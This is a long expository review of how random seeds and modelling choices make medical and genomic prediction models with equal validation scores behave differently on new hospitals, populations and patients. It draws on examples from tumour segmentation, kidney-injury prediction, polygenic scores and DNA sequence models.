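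For the tumour core, the detector-free system had an average Dice of 0.696 on the Nigerian scans. One version of the pipeline scored lower, one was within 0.001, and one scored higher. A team that trained the detector only once could therefore have reported either system as better, depending on the seed. Kaşkaya and Şen conclude that nobody should compare systems on out-of-domain data using a single training run. They cite an experiment with 50 retrained copies of nnU-Net, a segmentation network, as further evidence.

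The three core detectors differed by less than 0.01 in F1 score, which combines the share of tumour regions a detector found with the share of its boxes that were correct. On the 24 BraTS2020 patients, the pipeline's Dice varied by 0.018, about a third of the range on the Nigerian scans. The Nigerian set is four times as large, so a shortage of patients doesn't explain its wider range, though it could in the retinal experiment. But Dice may vary more from patient to patient in the Nigerian set, which would add noise, and three runs give only a rough idea of the true spread.

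The results from Spain show that a new hospital doesn't always make the seed matter more. The pipeline's range for the tumour core was 0.003 there, smaller than on the BraTS2020 patients, though the Spanish collection defines the core more narrowly, so the scores aren't fully comparable. But for the detector-free system, Spain had the widest range of the three.

To find out where the pipeline lost accuracy, Kaşkaya and Şen also gave the segmentation model correct boxes, taken from the reference outlines. The difference from the normal pipeline is the loss due to the detector. For the whole tumour, this loss was larger on the Nigerian patients than on the BraTS2020 patients with both detector seeds (0.091 versus 0.006 with the first, and 0.076 versus 0.006 with the second).

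With the first seed, nine of the 95 Nigerian patients accounted for 60% of the loss. Each had a Dice below 0.5, usually because the detector drew no box on slices that contained a tumour. With correct boxes, all nine had a Dice of at least 0.5.

On the slices where these nine patients had a tumour, the detector's highest confidence was typically 0.18, far below the 0.55 cut-off for drawing a box. A slightly different detector would probably miss these tumours too, which fits the small difference between the two seeds. For the tumour core, more cases may lie close to the cut-off, so whether the detector draws a box could depend on the seed. One patient whose Dice rises from 0 to 0.85 adds 0.009 to the average of 95 patients, so six or seven such patients would be enough to produce the whole range of 0.058. This explanation is only a conjecture, but a team could check it by counting the patients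 each of its models misses completely.

Other failures didn't depend on the seed. The detector-free system had a Dice below 0.5 for two Nigerian patients with all three adapter seeds, and the pipeline failed on the same two. Four of the pipeline's nine failures involved tumours low in the brain and near the midline. A simple automatic rule found none in that position among the detector's 258 training patients. If the position caused these failures, the detector needs more varied training data rather than another seed. But two of the four scans seemed to cut off part of the brain, which can make a tumour look lower than it is.

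A preprocessing mistake had a larger effect on the whole-tumour results than any change of seed. The software initially relied on every scan having a background value of exactly zero. The Spanish scans did not, so it discarded around half of the brain. When Kaşkaya and Şen corrected this, the loss due to the detector in Spain fell from 0.069 to 0.018. A sharp drop in performance at a new site is a good reason to check for this kind of mistake before retraining.

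### What makes the effect of the seed large or small

The brain tumour study is the most useful evidence here because it compares two regions on the same scans with the same type of detector. The core was harder to detect even on the BraTS2020 patients, where the loss due to the detector was 0.075 to 0.093, compared with 0.006 for the whole tumour. The seed also mattered more for the core. If the same is true of other tasks, a team with limited computing time should spend its extra training runs on the tasks where its model makes the most mistakes in ordinary validation. The Spanish scans are the one clear exception, as all three core detectors did well on them.

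Keeping most of the network fixed may reduce this variation, but the evidence is mixed. Retraining a linear classifier on fixed features made almost no difference on Camelyon17, and changing the adapter's seed moved the whole-tumour score by at most 0.006. Yet MedCLIP's calibration varied noticeably even though only the prompt was trained, and the ten retinal models shared pre-trained weights but still varied more on the new camera. Training on only 16 examples per class may have contributed to MedCLIP's instability, but *MVC-Bench* did not repeat the seed comparison with larger training sets.

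The choice of metric can hide a large effect. Two retinal models with similar AUCs could lead to different numbers of referrals, and an average over many tests, like *Nanopath*'s, can stay almost constant while performance at one hospital changes. Such effects are easier to see when a study reports the spread between seeds separately for each site and target region, along with calibration and the number of complete failures.

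## Health-record risk prediction: time of day and laboratory orders

An electronic health record reflects both the patient's condition and how the hospital works. For example, a rising level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, suggests kidney trouble in any hospital. The time of the blood draw has much less to do with the kidneys. Many wards take routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' round, so a sample taken at three in the afternoon may mean that someone was worried about the patient. The other tests ordered with it provide similar information, because a doctor who suspects a serious illness usually orders more of them.

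Patients' physiology and hospital routines can both predict illness well at the hospital that supplied the training data, so a good score on that hospital's data doesn't show which of the two a model uses. Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan (2018), in *Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models*, warn that models built on health records may rely on patterns in how people seek care. These patterns differ between groups of patients, so a model trained on one population can predict poorly in another. Hospital routines create the same risk, because moving the morning blood round or changing the standard set of tests alters the records without any change in patients' kidney function.

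### The acute kidney injury experiment

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes a 2020 experiment on whether models with similar validation scores depend to different degrees on the time of day and laboratory orders. The team used the records of 703,782 US veterans to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Ordering habits also affect the labels, because doctors diagnose the injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, and an injury that nobody tests for is not recorded.

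The models were recurrent networks, which read a record in time order and update their prediction as new entries arrive. The team used three types of recurrent unit, including the long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, and trained each type with five random seeds, for 15 models in total.

The 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on held-out patients, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (the share of injuries that the model finds). The team normalised this area to adjust for how common the injury is.

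The team then shifted the time of day in the test records without changing the measurements. It also removed all laboratory results except those in the basic metabolic panel, a common group of blood tests that includes creatinine, glucose and salts such as sodium and potassium. This is a contrastive test because each altered record can be compared with its original.

The models' scores spread further apart on the altered records than on the originals, though the size of the increase depends on the baseline. In-domain scores span 2.0 points overall, but only 1.1 to 1.2 points when broken down by time of day. Comparing original and altered records within the same breakdown is fairer, because using the overall range as the baseline for the time-of-day results would understate the increase.

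### Two LSTM models that differ only in seed

To see the effect on individual patients, the team examined two of the LSTM models, numbers 1 and 5, which differed only in their random seed.

For each prediction, the team calculated the change in risk as a percentage of the original risk, so a fall from 20% to 15% is a change of −25%. The same alterations to the same records changed the two models' predicted risks by different amounts.

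Some of these changes crossed the alert threshold, so a patient the model had flagged as at risk no longer triggered an alert, or the reverse. Both models had flipped decisions, but few were for the same patients at the same times.

Because the overlap is small, a hospital that audits one model's flipped decisions can't assume its findings also describe the next retrained copy, even though the two copies flip decisions equally often. If each model flips 100 decisions and 20 of these are the same, a hospital that examined every flipped decision from the first would have seen only a fifth of those from the second.

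### How far the kidney experiment supports the conclusion

Both versions of the test use the same patients, so a shortage of test cases can't explain the wider spread. This is an advantage over the retinal camera experiment, where the new camera's test set was much smaller than the standard one. Sampling noise could still contribute if the alterations made more cases uncertain.

The 15 models differ in both seed and type of recurrent unit, which makes it hard to isolate the seed's effect. If one type of unit depends more on the time of day than another, the scores will spread out on the altered records even if the seed has no effect. The two LSTM models differ only in seed, so they show that the seed alone can change which patients' alerts flip, but they are only one of ten possible pairs among the five LSTM seeds. Estimating how much the seed usually matters would require measuring the spread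 separately for each type of unit, and with only five seeds per type, the estimate would be rough.

Whether the models were tied on validation is also debatable. A two-point gap is nearly 6% of a score of about 35, and a developer might well prefer the model at the top of that range. The gap doesn't explain why two models respond differently to the same altered record, but it weakens the claim that developers had no reason to choose between them on validation scores.

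The alterations may be unrealistic. In most hospitals, it would be unusual for a seriously ill patient's record to contain only a basic metabolic panel. A model's answer may be close to arbitrary when the combination of entries is very rare in its training data, and copies trained with different seeds can give different answers. Part of the spread might therefore never appear in a real hospital, where a change in routine would be milder and would affect many entries together.

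D'Amour and colleagues also grant that neither factor is purely operational. A blood test at an unusual hour may reflect a nurse's correct judgement that a patient is getting worse. Removing the other laboratory results takes away real measurements as well as evidence that clinicians suspected a problem, so a good model should change some of its predictions. The test shows that the copies differ in how much they change their predictions, but it can't show which copy is right.

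A supplementary result strengthens the argument about time of day. When the team removed the timestamp from the input, in-domain performance stayed at 0.368 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models therefore predicted kidney injury equally well without the recorded time, but models given the time still changed their predictions when it changed.

A model can still depend on hospital routine after the timestamp is removed, because the record still shows which tests were chosen, and the order of events can reveal the approximate time. A more realistic test would compare each model's alerts before and after a hospital moved its blood round by several hours. The patients would differ between the two periods, but the combinations of entries would be real.

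### Stable averages in other health data

In other work, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found that results varied very little between seeds when they rechecked some of the datasets in their benchmark, TableShift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* describes 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy, each with test data from a different group than the training data.

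The change of group mattered much more. The table shows how far accuracy fell in three of the hospital tasks for the best tuned tree-based model.

| Prediction | What differs between training and test patients | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital after admission to intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 points |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 points |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | Where the patient was admitted from | 5.9 points |

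A change in how common the outcome is can cause a fall of this size, even if the model has not learned the wrong cues. If 8% of patients die in the training group and 14% in the new group, a model that predicts survival for everyone would be 92% accurate in the first and 86% in the second, a fall of six points. Across all 15 tasks and 19 types of model, in-domain accuracy and the change in the outcome's frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new groups.

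The small effect of the seed is consistent with the kidney experiment, because models with equal accuracy can still fail on different patients. The type of data may also matter. TableShift's tasks use structured tables, whereas the kidney models take long sequences of related entries as input, which probably gives them more ways to reach the same score. This is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two formats on the same patients.

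### Ten training runs on one hospital's records

Averages were again stable but individual results unstable within a single hospital system, without any change in the data. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) used Stanford records from about 1.6 million people. On the first day of each month, its models predicted who would have an emergency admission within 30 days. Three further models predicted admissions for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), diabetes and heart failure.

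Much of the input described patients' care rather than their physiology. It included diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions and types of visit. For laboratory tests and vital signs, it recorded which measurements were taken and roughly how long ago, but not the results.

For each task, the team trained a small neural network ten times with different seeds and did the same with logistic regression. It then used Kendall's τ to compare how the ten copies of each model ranked the patients. Two copies put approximately (1 − τ)/2 of all pairs of predictions in opposite order.

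| Predicted admission | Network: average τ | Pairs in opposite order | Logistic regression: average τ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.931 | 3.4% | 0.965 | 1.8% |
| COPD | 0.954 | 2.3% | 0.927 | 3.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.588 | 20.6% | 0.906 | 4.7% |
| Heart failure | 0.885 | 5.8% | 0.987 | 0.7% |

Logistic regression has only one best solution, so in theory every training run should give identical rankings. The team trained it with the same kind of step-by-step optimiser as the network, and the runs probably stopped near that solution without reaching it.

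The diabetes network was by far the least stable, and it had the fewest positive cases to learn from. Only 701 of about 5 million predictions in its training and validation data were followed by a diabetes admission, compared with 104,123 positive cases for emergency admissions. This shortage may explain much of the difference in stability, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

A low standard deviation in the overall score would have hidden the problem. Across all the tasks, the standard deviation of the area under the precision-recall curve was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the diabetes network's score was only 0.0057, so a standard deviation below 0.01 could still be large relative to that score.

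A care manager may have time to call only the 30 patients ranked highest, so Lopez-Martinez and colleagues also compared these short lists. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of patients on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of 30 share 20 patients, the index is 20/40, or 0.5. The network's lists overlapped less than those from logistic regression in all four tasks, and the overlap was smallest for the shortest lists. The emergency model's predictions changed most between runs for the patients with the highest predicted risks.

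The ten networks' lists of the 30 patients at highest risk of an emergency admission also differed in their share of women or men, by up to 10.0 percentage points, or about three patients per list. Replacing each network with an average of ten reduced this range to 4.9 points and cut the share of pairs of patients ranked in opposite order from 3.4% to 1.0%. The AUC stayed at 0.911.

### Two hundred copies of an intensive-care model

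More training runs reveal larger disagreements. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 copies of a recurrent network, differing only in their random seed, to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital. The copies' AUCs on the test set averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and as a group they were well calibrated.

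For some patients, however, the highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. This is a worst case, since it compares the two most extreme of 200 models for the patients with the widest gaps. A hospital that retrained its model once would usually see a smaller change, but it couldn't tell from a single model which patients' predicted risks would change a lot.

Dusenberry and colleagues then gave each copy its own alert threshold, set to detect 70% of deaths. This removes disagreements that arise only because one copy predicts slightly higher risks for everyone. The copies were still divided on some patients, but nearly all made the same decision for others.

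Across the 200 copies of the model, those that performed better for men also tended to perform worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44. Sampling noise alone would not normally produce this pattern, because the men and women are different people and chance errors in one group should be unrelated to those in the other. The result comes from 3,089 male and 2,548 female cases in the validation set. A split-half check would show whether a copy that favoured one sex in this set would do so again with new patients.

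### When the training patients change as well

Retraining with a new seed keeps the training patients the same, but those patients are also partly a matter of chance. If the hospital had started collecting data a month later, it would have had a somewhat different sample. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend testing the effect of this with the bootstrap:

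1. Draw patients at random from the training data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the entire model-building process on this sample, including any choice of predictors or settings.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of every patient in the original data.
4. Do this at least 200 times.

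If pᵢ is the original model's risk for patient i, and p_bi is the risk from bootstrap model b, the instability for that patient is the average absolute difference over the B models:

instabilityᵢ = (1/B) × Σ |p_bi − pᵢ|

A plot of all the bootstrap risks against the original risk shows where on the risk scale the predictions are least stable. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (2023) calls the collection of bootstrap models a multiverse.

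Riley and Collins used data from GUSTO-I, a trial with 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They used seven factors, such as age and low blood pressure, to predict death, first with all the patients and then with small random samples. The LASSO in the table is a form of logistic regression that shrinks the effects of weak predictors or drops them.

| Training data | Method | Average instability | Example of a patient's range |
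|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients | Logistic regression | 0.3 points | |
| 752 patients | LASSO | 1.9 points | Original risk 40%: about 20% to 60% |
| 752 patients | Random forest, shallow trees | 1.9 points | |
| 752 patients | Random forest, default settings | 4.7 points | Original risk 10%: 0% to 50% |
| 300 patients | Logistic regression | 3.0 points | Original risk 50%: 10% to 80% |

The sample of 752 patients met the minimum size that Riley and Collins recommend for a model with seven predictors. That minimum is meant to make the average risk accurate and limit overfitting, but it doesn't guarantee stable predictions for individuals. Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable: the average risk, the whole distribution of risks, the risks in subgroups, and the risk of each individual. An AUC relates to the whole distribution, but a doctor deciding about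 one patient needs that patient's predicted risk to be stable.

The two random forests used the same patients and predictors but differed in how deep their decision trees could grow. Limiting the depth cut the average instability by more than half, so more data may not be the only way to make unstable predictions more stable.

The bootstrap measures variation from the training sample, which reseeding misses. A logistic regression fitted to 300 patients looks perfectly stable when only the seed changes, but the bootstrap shows that it is far from stable. For a neural network, each bootstrap model usually has a new seed as well as a new sample, so the spread combines both effects. Training with several seeds on each bootstrap sample separates them but takes several times as many runs.

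*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026) uses data from a long-running cohort study of children rather than hospital records, and describes its model as stable. For a child with an original risk of 20%, 95% of the bootstrap risks lay between 10% and 30%. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so the child would count as high-risk throughout that range. The same variation would matter more for a child with an original risk of 9%, because it could put the child below the threshold. The distance from the threshold therefore belongs in any report on stability, along with the width of the range.

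### Disagreement between established clinical scores

Conflicting risk estimates for the same patient long predate neural networks. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a 1995 comparison of two standard scores for predicting death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II. Across 11,320 patients, the two scores had similar discrimination and calibration, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But their predictions for the same patient differed by 10 to 20 percentage points in 19.1% of cases and by more than 20 points in another 19.8%.

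Researchers applied four published models that predict death after a heart attack to all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.33 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models disagreed even though the dataset was large enough to make one logistic regression almost perfectly stable.

Stern argues that such disagreement is unavoidable, because a person has no single true risk. He gives an example with six patients, three of whom will have an event such as a heart attack. A method divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine such divisions, all with the same calibration and discrimination, but no patient is in the same group in all nine. Each patient who has the event is in the high-risk group in six of the divisions, and each of the others is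 in it in three.

Every patient belongs to many groups at once, such as people of the same age or people with the same creatinine, and each group has its own event rate. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. The risk scores APACHE II and MPM II use 12 and 13 risk factors but share only three: coma, creatinine and blood oxygen level. Both scores could be exactly right about the groups they define and still give one patient very different risks.

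This defence doesn't work as well for two networks that differ only in their seed. Both receive the same record, so in principle their predictions describe the same group, everyone with that record. If one predicts a risk of 10% and the other 40%, they can't both be right about that group, even if each is well calibrated on average. Hardly any two patients have identical records, so a hospital can't count outcomes within that group to find out which network is closer. It can instead check each network's predicted risks against outcomes in broader groups, such as patients whose blood samples came from the routine morning round and patients whose samples came at other hours.

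## Genomics: risk scores in new populations and DNA-sequence models

One well-understood reason that different genetic models can perform equally well is that people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. Several genetic variants can therefore predict a trait almost equally well even if only one of them affects it.

A variant is a position in the genome where people's DNA differs, usually by a single letter. Most chromosomes come in pairs, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version of the variant. A polygenic risk score multiplies this count, x, by a weight, w, for each of m variants and adds up the results:

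score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

The weights come from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which measures how strongly each variant is associated with a disease or trait across many people.

### Why neighbouring variants are hard to separate

When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, the two chromosomes of each pair swap a few long segments. A swap rarely separates two nearby variants, so the variants stay correlated for many generations. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and often measure it by r², which is 0 if the variants are uncorrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other.

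If r² between two variants is close to 1, a GWAS finds nearly the same association for both, whichever is causal. Recruiting more people from the same population is a slow way to identify the causal one, because hardly anyone carries one variant without the other.

The correlation between variants also depends on a population's history. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the migration out of Africa reduced genetic diversity among the migrants' descendants. African populations have kept more diversity, and correlations between their variants extend over shorter distances. For example, *Multi-ancestry meta-analysis of keloids uncovers novel susceptibility loci in diverse populations*, a study of raised scars, reports two variants with an r² of 0.48 in European populations and 0.003 in African ones.

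### Two scores that tie in one population

Suppose that variant C raises eye pressure by 0.5 mmHg per copy and that its neighbour T has no effect. In both populations, 40% of chromosomes carry C and 40% carry T, but the two occur together more often in population A:

| Of every 100 chromosomes | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Carry both C and T | 39 | 24 |
| Carry only C | 1 | 16 |
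| Carry only T | 1 | 16 |
| Carry neither | 59 | 44 |
| r² | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Here r is the share of chromosomes with both variants minus the 0.16 expected if the variants were unrelated, all divided by 0.4 × 0.6. For population A, r is 0.23/0.24, or 0.96.

A team with data only from population A fits one score using C, with a weight of 0.5, and another using T, with a weight of 0.48. If eye pressure has a variance of 12 in both populations, the average squared errors are:

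| Prediction | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| The population average for everybody | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Score using C | 11.88 | 11.88 |
| Score using T | 11.89 | 12.03 |

The gap of 0.01 in population A is too small to detect reliably even with 9,662 test participants, since its standard error would be about 0.007. In population B the gap is 0.15, and the score using T does worse than predicting the average for everyone. The weight on T is right only if people with T nearly always have C too, which is not the case in population B. A full score contains many variants, each of which could be either the causal one or a stand-in like T.

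### A thousand scores for eye pressure

To avoid counting the same signal several times, geneticists often group correlated variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. The widely used program PLINK normally keeps the variant with the strongest association. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested how much the choice of representative affects scores that predict intraocular pressure, the pressure inside the eye.

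The team used data from UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers. It started with 4,054 genetic variants in 129 clusters and built 1,000 risk scores, each using a different set of variants to represent the clusters. It fitted the scores to 82,309 British participants, then tested them on 9,662 other British participants and 14,898 whom the team labeled "non-British".

All the scores had nearly the same error in the British test set, but their errors varied more in the non-British set. The non-British set is the larger of the two, unlike the new test set in the retinal camera experiment, so a shortage of test participants can't explain the greater variation.

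A score's rank in the British set also poorly predicted its rank in the non-British set. The rank correlation was 0.135 (95% interval 0.070 to 0.20), so one ranking accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. This is probably partly because the scores' errors in the British set were so similar that chance largely determined their order. The interval may be too narrow, because it reflects the number of scores, and all 1,000 were tested on the same people. PLINK's standard choice did no better in the non-British set than the random choices.

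The scores differ because of a modelling choice, not a random seed. Once the variants are fixed, every seed normally produces the same fitted score, so reseeding would have made this pipeline look stable. A team that always follows PLINK's rule also gets the same score each time from the same data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much retraining would change a score. It shows that the rule selects one of many equally good scores without a reason to expect that one to transfer best. A team with a different sample, or with a genotyping chip that reads other variants, could easily end up with different representative variants.

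With an average of 31 variants per cluster, there are up to about 10¹⁹³ possible combinations. Testing a thousand random combinations, like retraining a network with a handful of different seeds, gives only a lower bound on the range of results. The experiment also covers just one trait, and the "non-British" group can combine people whose ancestry differs from the training group's to very different degrees. Even so, it shows that a simple linear model can be underspecified.

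### Other reasons why scores transfer poorly

Scores would lose some accuracy in a new population whichever representatives a team chose. Suppose that 40% of chromosomes in one population carry the causal variant C, but only 5% do in another, and that each copy has the same effect in both. The variance that C explains is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of chromosomes that carry it. This quantity is 0.48 in the first population and 0.095 in the second, so even a score that uses C itself explains only about a fifth as much variance in the second. Scores also lose accuracy when a variant's effect differs in the new population or when the environment has more influence on the trait there.

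In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the accuracy lost in new populations comes from differences in linkage and allele frequency together. They applied scores based on GWAS of people with European ancestry to other groups in UK Biobank. For each trait, they compared the accuracy a score retained with the accuracy expected if only linkage and allele frequency differed. If a score is expected to keep 79% of its accuracy but keeps 31%, these two factors explain 21 of the 69 percentage points lost, or about 30% of the loss.

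| Ancestry | Accuracy relative to Europeans | Expected from linkage and allele frequency alone | Share of the loss these explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 28% | 36% | 83% |
| East Asian | 31% | 79% | 33% |
| South Asian | 54% | 87% | 25% |

Each column averages over a somewhat different set of traits, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two. The paper's abstract gives slightly different averages for relative accuracy (24%, 37% and 51%).

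Linkage and allele frequency thus seem to be the main problem for people of African ancestry but a smaller one for the two Asian groups. Heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences explain, may account for some of the remaining loss of accuracy. When Alemu and colleagues added heritability to the calculation for height in people of African ancestry, the three factors together explained nearly 100% of the loss. Most other traits had too few participants for a precise estimate.

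The formula isn't exact. For LDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry, the share of the loss it assigns to linkage and allele frequency exceeds 100%, so the score transferred better than predicted. The analysis evaluates only one score per trait, so the 83% doesn't estimate how much accuracy a better choice of variants would recover.

Effects and environments are harder to separate from ancestry. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, built scores from 336,923 UK Biobank participants and tested them on 69,500 others. They compared each person's genetic distance from the first group with the score's prediction error for that person. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in squared error between individuals. For most of the 15 traits, a neighbourhood deprivation index explained more of this variation than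 genetic distance did, though still no more than 0.53%.

Ancestry can still matter despite these low figures. One person's squared error depends mostly on influences that the score leaves out, so no single factor could explain much of it. But when Wang and colleagues averaged over groups of 278 people, accuracy for height fell steadily with genetic distance.

They also found signs that some variants' effects differ between groups. When they re-estimated the effects in the test participants genetically closest to the original sample, the effects of 31.7% of the variants in the score for lymphocyte count (a measure of immune cells) changed direction, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides (a type of blood fat). Some weak effects would change direction by chance in the smaller sample, but triglyceride levels are about as heritable as lymphocyte count, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the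 gap.

*Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* (Aw, Mandla and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent studies have found the causal effects of genetic variants to be similar across ancestries on average. It shows that these effects can still depend on the rest of a person's genome, so similar averages don't rule out differences in effect as a cause of polygenic scores transferring poorly.

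### What data from several populations can settle

Data from a second population can distinguish a causal variant from a neighbour with a similar estimated effect. In the example, a GWAS in population A would estimate an effect of 0.50 per copy for C and 0.48 for T. In population B, the estimates would be 0.50 and 0.17, which points to C as the causal variant.

Fine-mapping methods use such differences to estimate each variant's probability of being causal. They usually report a credible set, a small group of variants with, for example, a 95% probability of containing the causal one. In *A genetic map of human metabolism across the allele frequency spectrum*, adding data from British people of African and Central or South Asian ancestry reduced the average credible set from nine variants to four in the regions tested. *Multi-ancestry Transcriptome-Wide Association Study Reveals Shared and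 Population-Specific Genetic Effects* used data from African American, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white participants. Its median credible set had four variants with all three groups and six with only two.

Four candidates still leave a choice of which variant represents the set, and the metabolism study describes its overall improvement as marginal. For blood sugar traits, the median set in *Combining functional annotation and multi-trait fine-mapping methods improves fine-mapping resolution* was larger, with 24 variants after multi-ancestry fine-mapping, though that study required a 99% probability that each set contained the causal variant. It also notes that adding ancestries makes the results worse in some regions of the genome, probably because effects differ between populations.

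*Systematic benchmarking of multi-ancestry fine-mapping under variant heterogeneity and LD mismatch* found that analysing all populations jointly is generally better for locating shared causal variants but can miss variants that occur in only some populations. Analysing each population separately and then combining the results is safer for those variants. Errors also arise when the correlations between variants come from a reference sample that doesn't match the people in the GWAS.

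Newer methods for building scores don't have to pick one representative per cluster. Oselu and colleagues describe PRS-CSx, which analyses several populations together but models linkage separately in each. It shrinks most weights towards zero and shares information across populations about which variants seem to matter. It produces a score for each population, and the team then learns the best mixture of these scores using separate people from the target population.

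BridgePRS estimates variant weights from a large GWAS in one population, then updates them with a smaller GWAS in the target population. It spreads weight over several correlated variants instead of trying to identify the causal one, which can help when the causal variant is missing from the data. Causal variants are often missing because many methods use a standard list of common variants (about 1.3 million by default for PRS-CSx).

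No risk-score method is best everywhere. In one comparison that Oselu and colleagues summarise, a multi-ancestry version of LDpred2 did better than PRS-CSx in UK Biobank participants of European and African ancestry. They warn that the reference sample, the list of variants and the tuning can change such rankings, and that results may differ as much between groups of participants as between methods. Comparing methods in one new population therefore gives a team limited grounds for choosing a method for another population.

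### Neural networks that predict gene activity from DNA

A polygenic score treats each variant as a separate input, and its weights come from comparing people. Sequence-to-activity models take a DNA sequence as input and predict its activity in different cells, such as how much a nearby gene is expressed. Researchers can estimate a variant's effect by changing one letter of the sequence and comparing the predictions before and after. In principle, this avoids the linkage problem because only one variant changes at a time.

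Most of these networks are trained on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. It gives them many places in the genome to learn from but only one version of each, so a good score on held-out stretches doesn't show that they can predict the effect of a one-letter change.

Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, trained five copies of Basenji2, one such model, which reads 131,072 letters of DNA at a time. The copies differed only in their random seed, and all performed similarly on the standard test set.

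The five copies made largely similar predictions on held-out parts of the reference genome. Bajwa and colleagues calculated the correlation between two copies' predictions for each of 5,313 types of measurement, and the median was above 0.9 for every kind of experiment. All five copies also usually made the same prediction about whether a stretch of DNA was active, but their predictions differed for about 20% of the stretches that experiments had shown to be active. Even at active sites where genes begin, all five were wrong about a further 20%.

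Agreement was much lower for variants that differ between people. The team tested variants that earlier fine-mapping had linked to changes in gene expression, and asked whether each copy predicted an increase or a decrease:

| Predictions of the five copies | Share of variants |
|---|---|
| All five correct | 29% |
| All five wrong | 16% |
| Copies disagree | 55% |

The 55% depends on the number of copies, because adding a sixth could raise it but not lower it. For a laboratory that retrains its model once, the rate at which two copies disagree is more useful. Among five copies, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree in a four-to-one split, and 6 disagree in a three-to-two split. Two copies would therefore predict opposite directions for between 22% and 33% of the variants on average.

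The copies of the network disagreed more often when the predicted effect was small, so many of the disagreements involve variants with almost no predicted effect. But the copies disagreed on at least 40% of variants in every type of regulatory region, including regions close to genes.

Agreement among the copies doesn't prove they are accurate either. All five were wrong in 16% of cases, far more than the 3% or so expected if their predictions were random. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the fine-mapping, which can pick a neighbour of the causal variant. The rest would be errors that the copies share, as in a structural failure, and training more copies with different seeds wouldn't reveal them.

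A majority vote of the five copies helped little. The vote was slightly more accurate than a single copy in 10 of 13 tissues when the copies predicted one kind of gene-expression measurement, but it was better in only five when they predicted how accessible the DNA is. A vote can't correct an error that all the copies make, and a three-to-two split is weak evidence for either direction.

Bajwa and colleagues also looked for where the copies diverge by inserting short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to, then changing one important letter in each. The copies' predictions generally agreed more on the effect of the whole pattern than on that of the changed letter. This fits the idea that the reference genome contains enough examples of each pattern for a network to learn it, but too few slightly altered versions.

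### Predictions for whole personal genomes

The disagreement persists when a person's variants are considered together. Bajwa and colleagues used the genomes of 421 people to predict the expression of 3,259 genes, then correlated each copy's predictions with the measured differences between people. For 2,181 genes (67%), the correlation was positive for some copies and negative for others.

With 421 people, a correlation between about -0.1 and 0.1 could be due to chance, so a change of sign within that range means little. But for many genes, two copies had correlations of similar size and opposite sign. Both copies detected that the gene's expression varies with people's DNA, but one ranked people roughly in reverse. Earlier work found the same pattern between networks with different designs. Since it also occurs between copies of one network, differences in design are probably not the main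 cause.

Bajwa and colleagues then compared the 100 genes where the copies' correlations varied most with 100 where they varied least. In these 200 genes, one to six variants per gene explained most of the variation in a copy's predictions. These variants tended to be important to only one copy in the genes where the correlations varied most, whereas all five copies often relied on the same variants in the genes where they varied least.

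The five copies learned only from human data. The published Basenji2 also learned from mouse data and performed somewhat better, so retrained copies of it might agree more. Five copies are also too few to establish the direction of any single variant's effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), which itself used five seeds, points out that even when all five agree, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05.

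### Retrained copies in newer work

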